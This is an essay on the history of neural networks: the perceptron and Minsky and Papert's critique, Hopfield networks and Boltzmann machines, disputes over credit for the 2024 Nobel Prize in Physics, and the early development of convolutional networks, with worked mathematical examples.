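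The simulated perceptron did learn, but its task was unusually easy for this kind of perceptron, which grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on the grid of sensors. Squares on the left overlap a lot with one another and hardly at all with squares on the right. Olazaran points out that the perceptron would have failed to tell squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared in random places.

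Jack Cowan, who worked on neural networks at the time, was harsher. In an interview that *Kernelled Connections* quotes, he recalled Rosenblatt claiming that an early perceptron could tell a circle from a triangle, and said this was "all wrong". But Papert wrote in *One AI or Many?* (1988) that a small perceptron can easily distinguish triangles from squares. Probably Papert meant what a perceptron could do with suitable association units, while Cowan meant what Rosenblatt's actual systems did.

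Rosenblatt complained in 1962 that the popular press had fallen on the story like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. Marshall Yovits, who handled the Navy's funding, told Olazaran that a government agency needs press releases to keep public support, and that critics were wrong to think Rosenblatt mainly wanted press coverage. In his technical writing, Rosenblatt was open about the perceptron's weaknesses. His 1962 book lists 15 unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers of connections and how to separate a figure from its background.

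Some of the exaggeration came from Rosenblatt himself rather than from reporters. In a 1959 paper, he wrote that "for the first time" there was a machine "capable of having original ideas". This claim to a first was inflated, given what perceptrons could do.

### The perceptron rule and exclusive-or

A response unit has a hard threshold, and gives 1 only if its weighted inputs add up to at least that threshold. Rosenblatt's training rule changes nothing when the answer is right. If the unit gives 0 when it should give 1, the rule raises the weight of every active input by a fixed amount and lowers the threshold by the same amount. If the unit gives 1 when it should give 0, the rule does the opposite. For a weight w with incoming signal x, output o, right answer t and step size η,

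change in w = η(t − o)x.

Suppose two inputs are both 1, their weights are 0.2 and 0.4, the threshold is 1 and the right answer is 1. The total is 0.6, so the unit wrongly gives 0. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become 0.7 and 0.9 and the threshold falls to 0.5. The total is now 1.6, and the unit gives 1.

Rosenblatt's convergence theorem of 1960 guarantees that the perceptron will eventually need no more corrections, as long as some setting of the weights gives the right answer to every example and training keeps returning to each one. This isn't obvious, because correcting one example can spoil the answer to another. Minsky did not believe it at first and later expressed "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for having guessed it. The theorem is a better basis for a claim to be first than the machine, because earlier networks had also learned some things, but their builders could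 offer no comparable guarantee.

The theorem does not help when no suitable weights exist. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 < θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ ≥ θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ ≥ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

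Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ > θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last inequality. No weights can satisfy all the inequalities, so no amount of training will find them.

One hidden unit solves the problem. It receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit receives both inputs with weights of 1 and the hidden unit with a weight of −2, and it has a threshold of 0.5.

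| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Researchers knew about the limits of single-layer networks before 1969. J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate them in a 1961 review. He wrote that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but that no one had found general criteria for teaching the intermediate layers.

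The popular statement that the perceptron could not compute exclusive-or is also imprecise. Rosenblatt's machine had a layer of fixed association units between its sensors and its outputs, and an association unit wired to both inputs can serve as the hidden unit in the table. The four inequalities apply to a single unit that receives only the raw inputs. Minsky and Papert needed a subtler argument to show that perceptrons as Rosenblatt designed them had serious limits.

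### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert analysed networks with one layer of adjustable weights, in which each association unit depends on only part of the picture. They thought a parallel machine was interesting only if it reached its decision by combining many simple, local observations. If one unit can use the whole picture and compute anything from it, that unit can make the decision alone, which leaves nothing to explain. They therefore measured a perceptron by its order, the largest number of points that any one association unit depends on.

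Minsky and Papert's clearest result is about parity, or whether the number of dark points in a picture is odd or even. Exclusive-or is parity for a picture of two points. They proved that to compute parity for a picture of any size, a perceptron needs at least one association unit that takes input from every point. They also studied connectedness, or whether the dark points form a single piece. The number of points a unit must take input from to compute this grows without limit as the picture grows, and is many hundreds for a picture of 100 by 100 points.

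Minsky and Papert had a simpler proof that a perceptron cannot always tell whether a figure is in one piece if its association units each take input from only a small circle of the picture. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a small change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves it in two pieces. The perceptron recognises the joined figures only if its total rises past the threshold when either end changes alone. No association unit takes input from both ends, so when both change, the two rises add up. The total goes even higher, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece. The contradiction has the same form as the one for exclusive-or.

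Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary computer can solve these problems easily. To test connectedness, for example, it can pick a dark point, erase it and everything joined to it, and check whether any dark points remain. Block replied in 1970 that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either, and asked whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph was even or odd. This was a fair defense of Rosenblatt, who wanted to model human perception, but it was less useful to the SRI group, which was trying to classify military map symbols and aerial photographs of tanks for the US Army.

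None of these theorems covers networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert wrote only a short passage about such networks. They saw "no reason to suppose" that the perceptron's virtues would carry over, and offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They also called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might find a powerful convergence theorem. Their conjecture was wrong about how useful multilayer networks would be, although backpropagation has no guarantee as simple as Rosenblatt's.

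### Who left, and when

Olazaran found in his 1989 interviews that two of the three largest neural network projects in the United States had stopped by about 1966. Widrow's group had combined ADALINEs into machines with up to 1,000 adjustable weights, but could not find a general way to train two layers at once. Widrow said that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Meanwhile, the learning rule he and Hoff had devised was working very well in radio antennas that adapted to reject interference, and Widrow left neural networks because the rule was more successful outside them. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used related methods to clean up telephone signals, and the rule later became standard in modems.

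These interviews took place more than 20 years after the events, so the exact dates are unreliable. Widrow recalled that Hoff left to join Intel in 1965 or 1966, but Intel was founded in 1968. Still, Widrow's group published its work on antennas in 1967, which supports the general order of events.

The SRI group had built Minos, a machine with 6,600 adjustable weights, under Army contracts that ended in January 1966. The group also failed to train a second layer. Charles Rosen, who obtained the Army's funding, said that money was running out and that it was "getting harder to do a little more each time". The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. This rival approach represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them by explicit rules. The group then built Shakey, a mobile robot, with money from the Defense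 Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA).

Rosenblatt never left the field, and in his last years he was still planning a perceptron called Tobermory, which was to see, hear and speak. The evidence about his funding is mixed. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more funding well before the book appeared. Richard O'Brien, who headed his division at Cornell University, said at a tribute in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until quite recently. O'Brien blamed the loss on the Mansfield amendment, a provision in the military budget for 1970 that limited the Pentagon to research directly relevant to the military. They could both be right if Rosenblatt kept his existing grants for some years but could not get larger ones. Neither of them blamed the book. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident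 in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday, and Olazaran could find little about how he had reacted to the book.

Neural networks showed other signs of losing ground early. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman edited *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI research, and left neural networks out because they judged progress on them "barely discernible".

The book cannot have caused departures that came before it, but Minsky and Papert's earlier campaign against perceptrons may have contributed to them. Minsky had been arguing with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, and he and Papert began work on the book in about 1963, so most people in the field knew their arguments long before 1969. Minsky also advised the SRI group a couple of times, and Rosen remembered that he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business".

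Olazaran explains the outcome mainly by allies and resources. Symbolic AI had ARPA's money and better access to computers, and Rosenblatt's side could not reply effectively. Olazaran's method rules out treating technical superiority as a cause, because he holds that scientists decide what is superior only when they settle a dispute. His own interviews can be explained without so strong a theory. Widrow, Rosen and Nils Nilsson of the SRI group all said they had been unable to train a second layer, and Widrow gave this as a reason for leaving. The technical problem was real, though rivalry and funding probably made the failure more damaging.

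### How the book got its reputation

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, re-examined the case using a distinction from the sociologist Trevor Pinch. As *Kernelled Connections* explains, researchers who work on a disputed result treat it as open to argument, while outsiders treat it as settled and use it to explain the past. In 1970 specialists were still arguing. Block wrote that perceptron researchers had taken the simple perceptron as "a temporary handhold", whereas Minsky and Papert treated it as the final structure. Widrow thought Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that their results were irrelevant to his work.

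Outside this small circle, people came to treat a set of theorems about one kind of neural network as a verdict on all of them. Symbolic AI researchers benefited. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" among the evidence for their approach. Widrow's group changed what ADALINE stood for, from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element", because neural networks were no longer popular.

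*Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a university course text, gives a careful version of the view that the book did real damage. It says the theorems were correct, but the way AI researchers interpreted them led to a "near-complete abandonment of neural network research for over a decade". This account rightly doesn't claim that the book proved neural networks useless, but it still blames the book's reception for a decline that was well under way by 1966. The claim that the book triggered an AI winter is harder to defend. Symbolic AI was growing in the late 1960s, and its supporters used the book to argue for their approach.

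Papert responded in 1988 by retelling the popular story as a version of Snow White, in which symbolic AI, jealous of ARPA's money, sends him and Minsky to kill her sister, neural networks. He admitted "some hostility in the energy behind the research", and said they had partly wanted to stop money and effort from going into practical uses of neural networks that he still considered misleading. But he said their main aim had been to find out which tasks such networks were good for. By his count, more than half of the book consists of findings in favour of perceptrons. He wrote that "being understood can be a fate as bad as death" in a culture that habitually passes judgement on whole kinds of machine, and he blamed this habit in AI for the book's reception.

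Papert also repeated the mistaken warning that neural networks would do badly on larger problems. He pointed out that one network showcased in the 1980s revival had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn exclusive-or.

His account of the book's reception is more convincing, but it is too lenient toward Minsky and Papert. Readers did stretch the theorems too far, but the pair's remark about sterility encouraged this, and they wanted to influence where funding went. Jeremy Bernstein, who profiled Minsky for *The New Yorker* in 1981, wrote that the two had "set out to kill the perceptron, or, at least, to establish its limitations". The wording is Bernstein's, but it fits the hostility that Papert later admitted.

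The book's reputation may have done more to discourage newcomers than to drive out existing researchers, though it is impossible to know how many people never entered the field because of it. When Paul Werbos failed to interest Minsky in backpropagation in the early 1970s, few people still considered the future of neural networks an open question.

### How a research programme dies

The evidence from the 1960s suggests that neural network research declined because research groups failed to solve a central problem, their contracts ended, and their members had better opportunities nearby. On this view, the field should revive when someone solves the problem, and neural networks did recover in the 1980s once researchers could train hidden layers. If the book had killed the field, it would show that a single negative result can end a research programme, even when it does not apply to the programme's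 most promising methods. The practical lesson would then be to protect minority approaches from influential critics.

But this does not explain why so few people worked on the problem in the meantime. Olazaran's account helps explain it, because a verdict can keep discouraging people long after they have forgotten what was proved. He also notes that the researchers who carried on in the 1970s were pushed to the margins of AI much more in the United States than in Europe. The technical problem was the same on both continents, so the difference suggests American funding and rivalries made the decline deeper than it had to be.

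## Hopfield networks, Boltzmann machines and the 2024 Nobel Prize

Physicists helped revive neural networks in the 1980s. The best known of them, John Hopfield of the California Institute of Technology, published a network in 1982 that works as a memory. Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and others soon extended it into the Boltzmann machine. In October 2024 Hopfield and Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks".

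Critics objected almost at once that others had published the main ideas up to ten years before Hopfield. They are largely right about the basic equations of the memory, but their case is weaker on the energy function, which made the network interesting to physicists, and on the charge of plagiarism.

### How a Hopfield network remembers

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) described a memory that finds a stored item from part of its contents, whereas an ordinary computer finds it by its address. His example was a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory could retrieve the whole reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", and an ideal one could do so even with the name misspelled "Vannier".

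Every unit in a Hopfield network connects to every other unit, with the same weight in both directions. Hopfield's units had the values 0 and 1, but the arithmetic is easier with −1 and 1. To store a pattern, the network sets the weight between two units to 1 if they have the same value in the pattern, and to −1 if they differ. To store several patterns, it adds together the weights for each. To recall one, it updates randomly chosen units one at a time. The chosen unit adds up the weighted states of the others, and becomes 1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative.

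Hopfield also gave every state of the network an energy,

E = −(the sum, over every pair of units i and j, of wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ),

where s is the state of a unit and w is the weight between the two.

Suppose four units store the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). Units 1 and 3 match, as do units 2 and 4, so each of those two pairs has a weight of 1. The other four pairs each have a weight of −1. In the stored pattern, each of the six pairs adds 1 to the sum, so the energy is −6. Flipping the first unit gives (−1, −1, 1, −1). The three pairs that include it now contribute −1 each and the other three still contribute 1 each, so the energy rises to 0.

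Under the update rule, the total for the first unit is (−1)(−1) + (1)(1) + (−1)(−1) = 3, which is positive, so the unit returns to 1 and the energy returns to −6. If the network updates another unit first, nothing changes, because the other three already match the signs of their totals.

With any symmetric weights, the energy can never rise. When a unit changes by an amount Δs, the energy changes by −Δs times that unit's total. (In the example, Δs is 2 and the total is 3, so the energy falls by 6.) The rule only moves a unit in the direction of its total, so each change lowers the energy. Since there are finitely many states, the network must eventually settle. *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2025) contains a computer-checked version of this convergence proof.

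The proof also requires the units to change one at a time. If all four changed together, the state (−1, 1, 1, −1) would turn into (1, −1, −1, 1) and back forever. This matters for the history because some earlier models updated all their units together.

Physicists picture the energy as a landscape in which the stored patterns lie at the bottoms of valleys. There are also valleys at patterns that were not stored. Reversing every sign in the stored pattern gives (−1, 1, −1, 1), which also has an energy of −6, and *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) shows that blends of three stored patterns can be stable too. When Hopfield stored five random patterns in 30 units and started from random states, about 85% of the trials ended in a stored memory and 10% in stable states with no obvious meaning.

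The network also has a limited capacity. Hopfield simulated networks of 30 and 100 units and estimated that they could hold about 0.15 patterns per unit before recall became badly unreliable. With 5 patterns in 100 units, recall was almost always perfect. With 15, about half the patterns came back with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into quite different patterns. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky later used the physics of disordered magnets to calculate a limit of about 0.138 for very large networks, close to Hopfield's estimate.

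A Boltzmann machine makes the updates random and adds hidden units, which let it capture more complicated regularities. It keeps moving between states rather than settling into one, and visits each with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where T is an adjustable number analogous to temperature. With the four units above and T = 2, the stored pattern is e³, or about 20, times as probable as the state with the first unit flipped. Training adjusts the weights until the visible units produce patterns about as often as they occur in the training data, so the machine can generate new examples as well as recall old ones. Each training step requires two long simulations, which made the original version too slow for most practical uses. Hinton later developed a faster way to train a restricted version, which has connections only between visible and hidden units, and used it in the 2000s to prepare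 deep networks for backpropagation.

### What others had already published

Hopfield did not present every part of his network as new. He took two-state neurons from McCulloch and Pitts and credited the storage rule to work by the physicist Leon Cooper. Others had used similar weights in linear networks, which have no thresholds. Given a cue that is 60% one memory and 40% another, a linear network returns a meaningless mixture. Hopfield's network will probably return the first memory, because its thresholds force a choice.

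Shun'ichi Amari had already combined such weights with threshold units in 1972. His network stored patterns as correlations between units and recalled a stored pattern from a similar one by feeding the units' outputs back to them. His storage and threshold rules are essentially the same as Hopfield's. Amari also covered sequences, in which one remembered pattern leads to the next. Hopfield tried this in 1982 but could not get past four patterns in a row. Amari also studied stability in a companion paper, *Pattern learning by self-organizing nets of threshold elements* (1972), which gives conditions under which a network forms a stable state from a set of patterns.

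The main differences are that Amari updated all units at once and did not have Hopfield's energy function. Schmidhuber, who considers Hopfield's work plagiarism, accepts both differences but says the order of updating hardly matters in practice. He made these points in March 2025, in a reply to Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), a mailing-list announcement of a discussion about the prize.

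Kaoru Nakano also published an associative memory with feedback in 1972, called the associatron. Its units had three values instead of two, so it resembles the Hopfield network slightly less than Amari's model does. In the Japanese-language article *History and Development of AI, Future Society and Civilization*, Amari (2025) writes that Nakano proposed an associative memory before he did. If the Hopfield network were renamed after the first person to have the general idea, Nakano would therefore be a candidate as well as Amari.

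William Little, an American physicist, studied persistent states in networks of on-off neurons in 1974. The 2025 review *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* describes his idea as similar to Hopfield's. Little also noticed that such networks resemble magnets, in which each atom points up or down and influences the others. Hopfield cited him, but wrote that their models had "limited formal similarity", because Little's neurons fired in step and the timing of their signals was central to his model. The link to magnetism was therefore not new in 1982, though Hopfield did much more with it.

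The work of Stephen Grossberg, an American mathematician and neuroscientist, is closest to Hopfield's second paper, published in 1984, which replaced the on-off units with units whose output varies smoothly. Grossberg had used equations of the same form, which he calls the Additive Model, since the late 1960s. In 1983 he and Michael Cohen published a Lyapunov function for a family of networks that includes the Additive Model. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that, like Hopfield's energy, never increases as the system runs.

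Dehghani concludes that associative memory, networks with feedback and symmetric connections did not begin with Hopfield. Hopfield combined them, so that the same equations described a neural network, a physical system and a memory. The energy function also lets a theorist prove, without following every unit, that a network will settle, and it shows which assumptions the proof needs. It was a substantial addition to a model that already existed.

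### What the Nobel committee wrote

*Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), the Nobel Committee for Physics' official account of the science behind the award, gives these predecessors one sentence. It describes a "parallel development", inspired by magnetic systems, in the study of the collective properties of networks with feedback. Amari, Nakano and Little appear only in that sentence's references, along with three earlier or related papers. The committee does not cite Grossberg.

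The sentence also describes Amari oddly, since he recalls being drawn to networks as models of the brain. A reader would not learn from it that anyone had published a network with nearly the same equations as Hopfield's. The committee then gives Hopfield's model about a page, explaining in detail the energy function and its connection to magnetism.

The committee is more careful about backpropagation. It writes that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" a scheme that others had applied to related problems, and cites Linnainmaa and Werbos. It considers the algorithm less important than their demonstration that networks with a hidden layer could learn previously impossible tasks. This account is close to what the evidence supports. But the committee repeats the official history of the perceptron, blaming Minsky and Papert's book for a gap in funding.

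### Schmidhuber's allegation of plagiarism

In his 2025 message, Schmidhuber called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". He alleges that Hopfield republished Amari's network without citing the 1972 paper, and omitted it again in a 2007 survey of Hopfield networks. He also argues that the 1985 Boltzmann machine paper should have cited Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who trained networks with several layers in Ukraine in 1965. He says it should have cited Amari's work on gradient descent too, as well as a 1975 model of disordered magnets by David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick.

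Schmidhuber accepts that some of the plagiarism he alleges may have been unintentional. But he argues that researchers who learn of an earlier discovery must correct the record, and that if they keep omitting it, an innocent mistake becomes deliberate. He uses a broad definition of plagiarism, shared by several universities, under which a missing citation can count even if nobody copied anything. Most people will take the word to mean that somebody copied, which the evidence does not show.

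The strongest fact on Schmidhuber's side is that Hopfield knew of Amari. The 1982 paper cites two of Amari's later papers, from 1977 and 1978, among earlier attempts to explain how useful behaviour emerges from simple neurons. Schmidhuber says these papers are on a separate topic, self-organisation, but Hopfield's reference list gives the 1977 title as "Neural theory of association and concept-formation", which sounds fairly close to associative memory. Hopfield could have found the earlier work through these papers, though it is unknown whether he did. Since he cited Amari's later papers, he was probably not trying to hide a source.

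Amari accepts that Hopfield rediscovered his ideas independently, although he has the best reason to doubt it. In the Science Portal interview *Japan's Top Researcher in Neural Networks*, he says that the winners "re-discovered our ideas and advanced them", and that he does not know what kind of mistake led Hopfield to cite the wrong paper.

The complaint about the Boltzmann machine is weaker. Ivakhnenko's method built up layers by fitting them to known answers, whereas the Boltzmann machine learned a probability distribution by simulation. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's model has a similar energy function, but its weights are random, so it has no rule for learning them from data. The Boltzmann machine draws more directly on Hopfield's work, as his fellow physicist Bialek (2024) plainly acknowledges in *Moving boundaries*, an appreciation of Hopfield.

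Schmidhuber also argues that Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines are irrelevant to modern AI, which depends much more on backpropagation. This is a reasonable objection to the committee's choice of topic, but it weakens his first complaint, because having published the Hopfield network first is a smaller achievement if the network hardly matters. Amari considers the network more important, and has said that a generalised form of associative memory now serves as the attention mechanism in large generative models.

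### The Honda Prize dispute

An earlier award had already led to a dispute over Hinton's share of the credit. The Honda Foundation in Japan gave Hinton its annual prize in 2019, and its announcement listed backpropagation among the technologies he had created. In a long critique published in April 2020, Schmidhuber objected to this and other statements and pointed to Linnainmaa's earlier work.

Hinton answered on Reddit, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the three authors had failed to cite earlier inventors because they did not know the history when they first published. Hinton did claim to have shown clearly that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, which he thought had made it popular. His example was a network that learned to represent words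 as lists of numbers to predict the next word in a sequence.

Hinton added that he had spent a lot of time correcting journalists who called him the inventor of backpropagation. In *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews, for example, he had said that he got too much credit for backpropagation and that press reports that he invented it were completely wrong.

Schmidhuber replied that Hinton had nevertheless accepted a prize whose announcement made the false claim, and that he should ask the Honda Foundation to correct it. He has also complained that Hinton's later surveys still did not cite Linnainmaa. These are fair criticisms of how the record gets corrected, but they are separate from the charge that Hinton claimed the invention for himself. The foundation made the inflated claim, and the Nobel committee, which could learn from this dispute, did not repeat it.

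### Grossberg's letters

Grossberg made his case on a computational neuroscience mailing list in October 2024. In *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, he wrote that the two laureates had won for models they did not discover. He said that Hopfield's 1984 model was his own Additive Model, and that he and Cohen had published its Lyapunov function first. He also said that someone had told him Hopfield knew of his work before publishing.

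The physicist Sara Solla replied that he had left out the most important paper, Hopfield's article, which appeared in print in April 1982. Cohen and Grossberg's paper reached its journal on 1 August that year. Grossberg answered that he and Cohen had tried to submit it in 1980 to the *Journal of Cybernetics*, but that the journal unexpectedly closed that year and the manuscript got lost. Solla objected that nobody could verify either the lost submission or the remark about what Hopfield knew.

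Hopfield was the first to publish the energy function for on-off units, in 1982. Cohen and Grossberg were the first to publish one for smooth units, in 1983, and Hopfield's 1984 paper did not cite them. Grossberg regards the 1982 function as a discrete version of theirs, but Hopfield published his first. Schmidhuber mentions a 1978 paper that used a Lyapunov functional to help prove that such networks converge, which would support Grossberg's case more than the lost manuscript does. If he is right, the general strategy was in print before Hopfield's 1982 paper, though his particular function was not.

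Solla also compared citations, counting 27,946 for Hopfield's 1982 paper, 3,344 for Cohen and Grossberg's, and 118 for a 1971 paper by Grossberg. Grossberg replied that "there is a difference between discovery and marketing". He is right that citation counts cannot show who was first. They are decent evidence of influence, but they also reflect the Matthew effect, the tendency of well-known scientists to get more credit. Hopfield was already well known for his work on how electrons move between large molecules and how cells correct chemical errors.

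Grossberg's complaint about Hinton was mostly about backpropagation, which he noted several people had developed earlier. Solla pointed out that Hinton's prize was for the Boltzmann machine. Grossberg then cited related models by his student James Williamson, but these date from the 1990s, so they don't affect the question of who was first.

### Whether the history leaves out Japan

The award frustrated many people in Japan. The *Asahi Shimbun* wrote in an editorial that Japanese researchers should have won too, and the Japanese Neural Network Society congratulated the winners but asked people not to forget the Japanese pioneers. Hansun Hsiung, who studies the history of this research at Durham University, argues that the problem extends beyond this prize. The standard history of neural networks is mostly North American. It treats the 1970s as a winter in which little happened, although researchers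 in Japan, Finland and Ukraine were laying foundations for deep learning.

Amari writes in his recollections that Japan had no AI winter because its researchers had so little money that there was nothing to cut. They were free to work on whatever interested them, and he thinks this is why they got ahead. Anyone who infers from cuts in American funding that the whole field stood still in the 1970s will therefore miss some of its most important work.

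Language explains only part of the missing credit. Few Americans could have read Amari's 1968 book, which was in Japanese. But his and Nakano's 1972 papers on associative memory were in English, in journals of the main American engineering society. A physicist in California could have read them but would have had little reason to look in engineering journals.

Boundaries between disciplines probably did as much as distance to keep work from being recognized. Grossberg worked in Boston and published some of his early papers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where Hopfield published in 1982 and 1984, yet he still feels overlooked. Werbos was at Harvard when he failed to interest people in backpropagation. Distance did matter for Amari, because being in Japan made it harder for him to correct the omission in person at American conferences and laboratories.

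Amari's public response was mild. Two days after the announcement, in *Comment from Dr. Shun-ichi Amari* (2024), he congratulated both winners and wrote that the origins of the field "can in part be traced to Japan". He later said he had considered claiming the origins for Japan alone, but thought this would disrespect predecessors such as Rosenblatt. In 2025 he was more direct, writing that Hopfield's model was exactly the same as his own, and that his was more general because it could also recall sequences. He still called Hopfield's work on capacity wonderful and the committee's decision reasonable, since it had chosen to honour work from the 1980s onwards that contributed directly to today's AI. He added that Japan had lacked the vision and the ability to turn its ideas into an industry.

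### Rewarding the work that changed a field

Hopfield's defenders mostly accept that he had predecessors and base their case on the research that followed his work. Kleinfeld (2024), in *Nobel honors for John Hopfield, who ushered attractor dynamics into neuroscience*, names Amari's 1972 paper as a precedent but credits Hopfield with tying the model to statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of interacting parts. Physicists were then studying disordered magnets intensely and could immediately apply their methods to his network. Within three years, Amit and his colleagues had worked out how many patterns it could store, and in 1988 Elizabeth Gardner showed that a different learning rule could store as many patterns as there are units.

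Hopfield's 1982 paper also influenced biology. In 1995 Sompolinsky adapted its idea to a ring of stable states that could represent a direction, and about twenty years later experimenters found that a circuit in the fly brain keeps track of the fly's heading in much this way. Kleinfeld's account is sympathetic to Hopfield, whom he knew at Bell Laboratories, but these developments are documented and clearly trace back to the 1982 paper. Nobody has shown a similar line of influence from Amari's 1972 paper to the physicists who entered the field in the 1980s.

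Wadhwa (2024), in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point*, argues more generally that refining and scaling an idea matters more than having it first, and compares Hinton to Steve Jobs, who did not invent the smartphone. The comparison supports rewarding influence. Wadhwa also says that Werbos's and Amari's work was critical to Hinton's advances, but there is little evidence for this claim.

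The wording of the prize weakens this defence. It honours "discoveries and inventions", which readers naturally take to mean that the winners had the ideas first. Up to three people can share a Nobel Prize, so the committee could have included Amari without dropping anyone. Hsiung acknowledges that there were good arguments that Hopfield and Hinton fitted the physics category better. Even so, the committee could easily have included a few sentences about Amari's published work in the scientific background.

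Amari won the 2025 Kyoto Prize, a major Japanese award, for his contributions to the theoretical foundations of AI and to information geometry, the branch of mathematics he established (Kyoto Prize, *Shun-ichi Amari*, 2025). Specialist histories such as Dehghani's now describe Hopfield's achievement as a synthesis, while shorter accounts still introduce the network as his 1982 invention.

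## Who first built convolutional, residual and attention networks

Two networks can share an equation and still differ in how they learn, what they are for and how well they work. Disputes about who invented a network design, or architecture, therefore depend on how similar an older design must be to count as the same one. This problem arose with Amari's and Hopfield's memory networks, and it arises again with three architectures that much of modern AI relies on. Convolutional networks made computers good at recognising images, residual connections made very deep networks trainable, and attention is the main operation in the language models behind chatbots. Schmidhuber, the most persistent critic of the 2024 Nobel Prize, traces residual connections and attention to his own group in Munich in 1991.

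One way to test such a claim is to write both designs as equations and see what has to change to turn the older into the newer. If very little does, the older work has a good claim to priority, though the test can't show that the older work influenced the newer.

### Convolution and the Neocognitron

A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights (a filter) at every position in a picture. For example, if a row of five dots has the brightnesses 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the filter (−1, 1) subtracts each dot's brightness from that of the dot to its right and outputs 0, 1, 0, 0. The 1 marks the edge between dark and light. The filter needs only two weights to detect this edge anywhere in the row, whereas a layer with a separate weight for each input-output pair would need 20.

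A downsampling layer then summarises neighbouring outputs. Max-pooling, which here keeps the larger of each pair, gives 1, 0. If the edge moves one dot to the left, the filter's output changes to 1, 0, 0, 0, but the summary is still 1, 0. A stack of such layers can therefore recognise a shape despite small shifts in its position.

Kunihiko Fukushima published this basic design in 1979 while working at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK. He called his network the Neocognitron, and History of Information's *The Neocognitron, Perhaps the Earliest Multilayered Artificial Neural Network* notes that people used it to recognise handwritten characters. The network averaged neighbouring outputs instead of keeping the largest, and it learned without backpropagation.

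Others added the missing parts over the next 14 years. Schmidhuber listed them in an August 2025 post, which the cryptocurrency exchange OKX republished.

| Year | Who | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Fukushima | Alternating layers of convolution and downsampling |
| 1987 | Alex Waibel | Backpropagation, in a "time-delay" network whose filters moved along a recording of speech |
| 1988 | Wei Zhang and colleagues | Backpropagation for filters that moved across a picture, tested on English letters |
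| 1989 | Yann LeCun and colleagues | A practical task, reading handwritten zip codes |
| 1990–93 | Yamaguchi and colleagues; Weng and colleagues | Max-pooling, first for speech and then for pictures |

Fukushima was the first to build the convolutional architecture. If a convolutional network must also learn its filters by backpropagation and work on images, the earliest known example is Zhang's, a year before LeCun's. Some definitions are looser. LIMSWiki's *Convolutional neural network* contrasts networks that learn their filters with older methods that used hand-designed ones, and Fukushima's Neocognitron qualifies by that standard because it learned its filters.

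Zhang's place in this list is recent, even in Schmidhuber's own accounts. His 2014 survey dated the combination of backpropagation and convolution to 1989. *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution* (Schmidhuber, 2021) dated it to 1987 and credited Waibel, but still left Zhang out. Schmidhuber had spent years searching for forgotten precursors and did not mention the 1988 paper until later, so it probably had little influence on the English-speaking researchers who made these networks popular. These revisions also show that the "first" in such a list is only the earliest example found so far.

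Convolutional networks became dominant much later. In 2011 Dan Ciresan and others in Schmidhuber's group trained a deep one, DanNet, on fast graphics processors. It misread 0.56% of the pictures in a traffic-sign contest, while people misread 1.16% on average. Schmidhuber calls this the first superhuman result in a visual recognition contest, though the result is limited to traffic signs. A similar network, AlexNet, won the better-known ImageNet contest in 2012.

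Schmidhuber wrote in 2025 that DanNet was mostly engineering, and that a lab's success with these networks depended mainly on whether it could afford up-to-date hardware. By his estimate, computing cost 100 times as much in 1979 as in 1989. That cost plausibly explains most of the delay, but Fukushima's aims mattered too. According to Durham University's *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI yet they're being written out* (2024), he wanted to understand the brain and had little interest in training the Neocognitron on larger datasets. NHK increasingly wanted practical technology, and he resigned in 1988.

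### Residual connections

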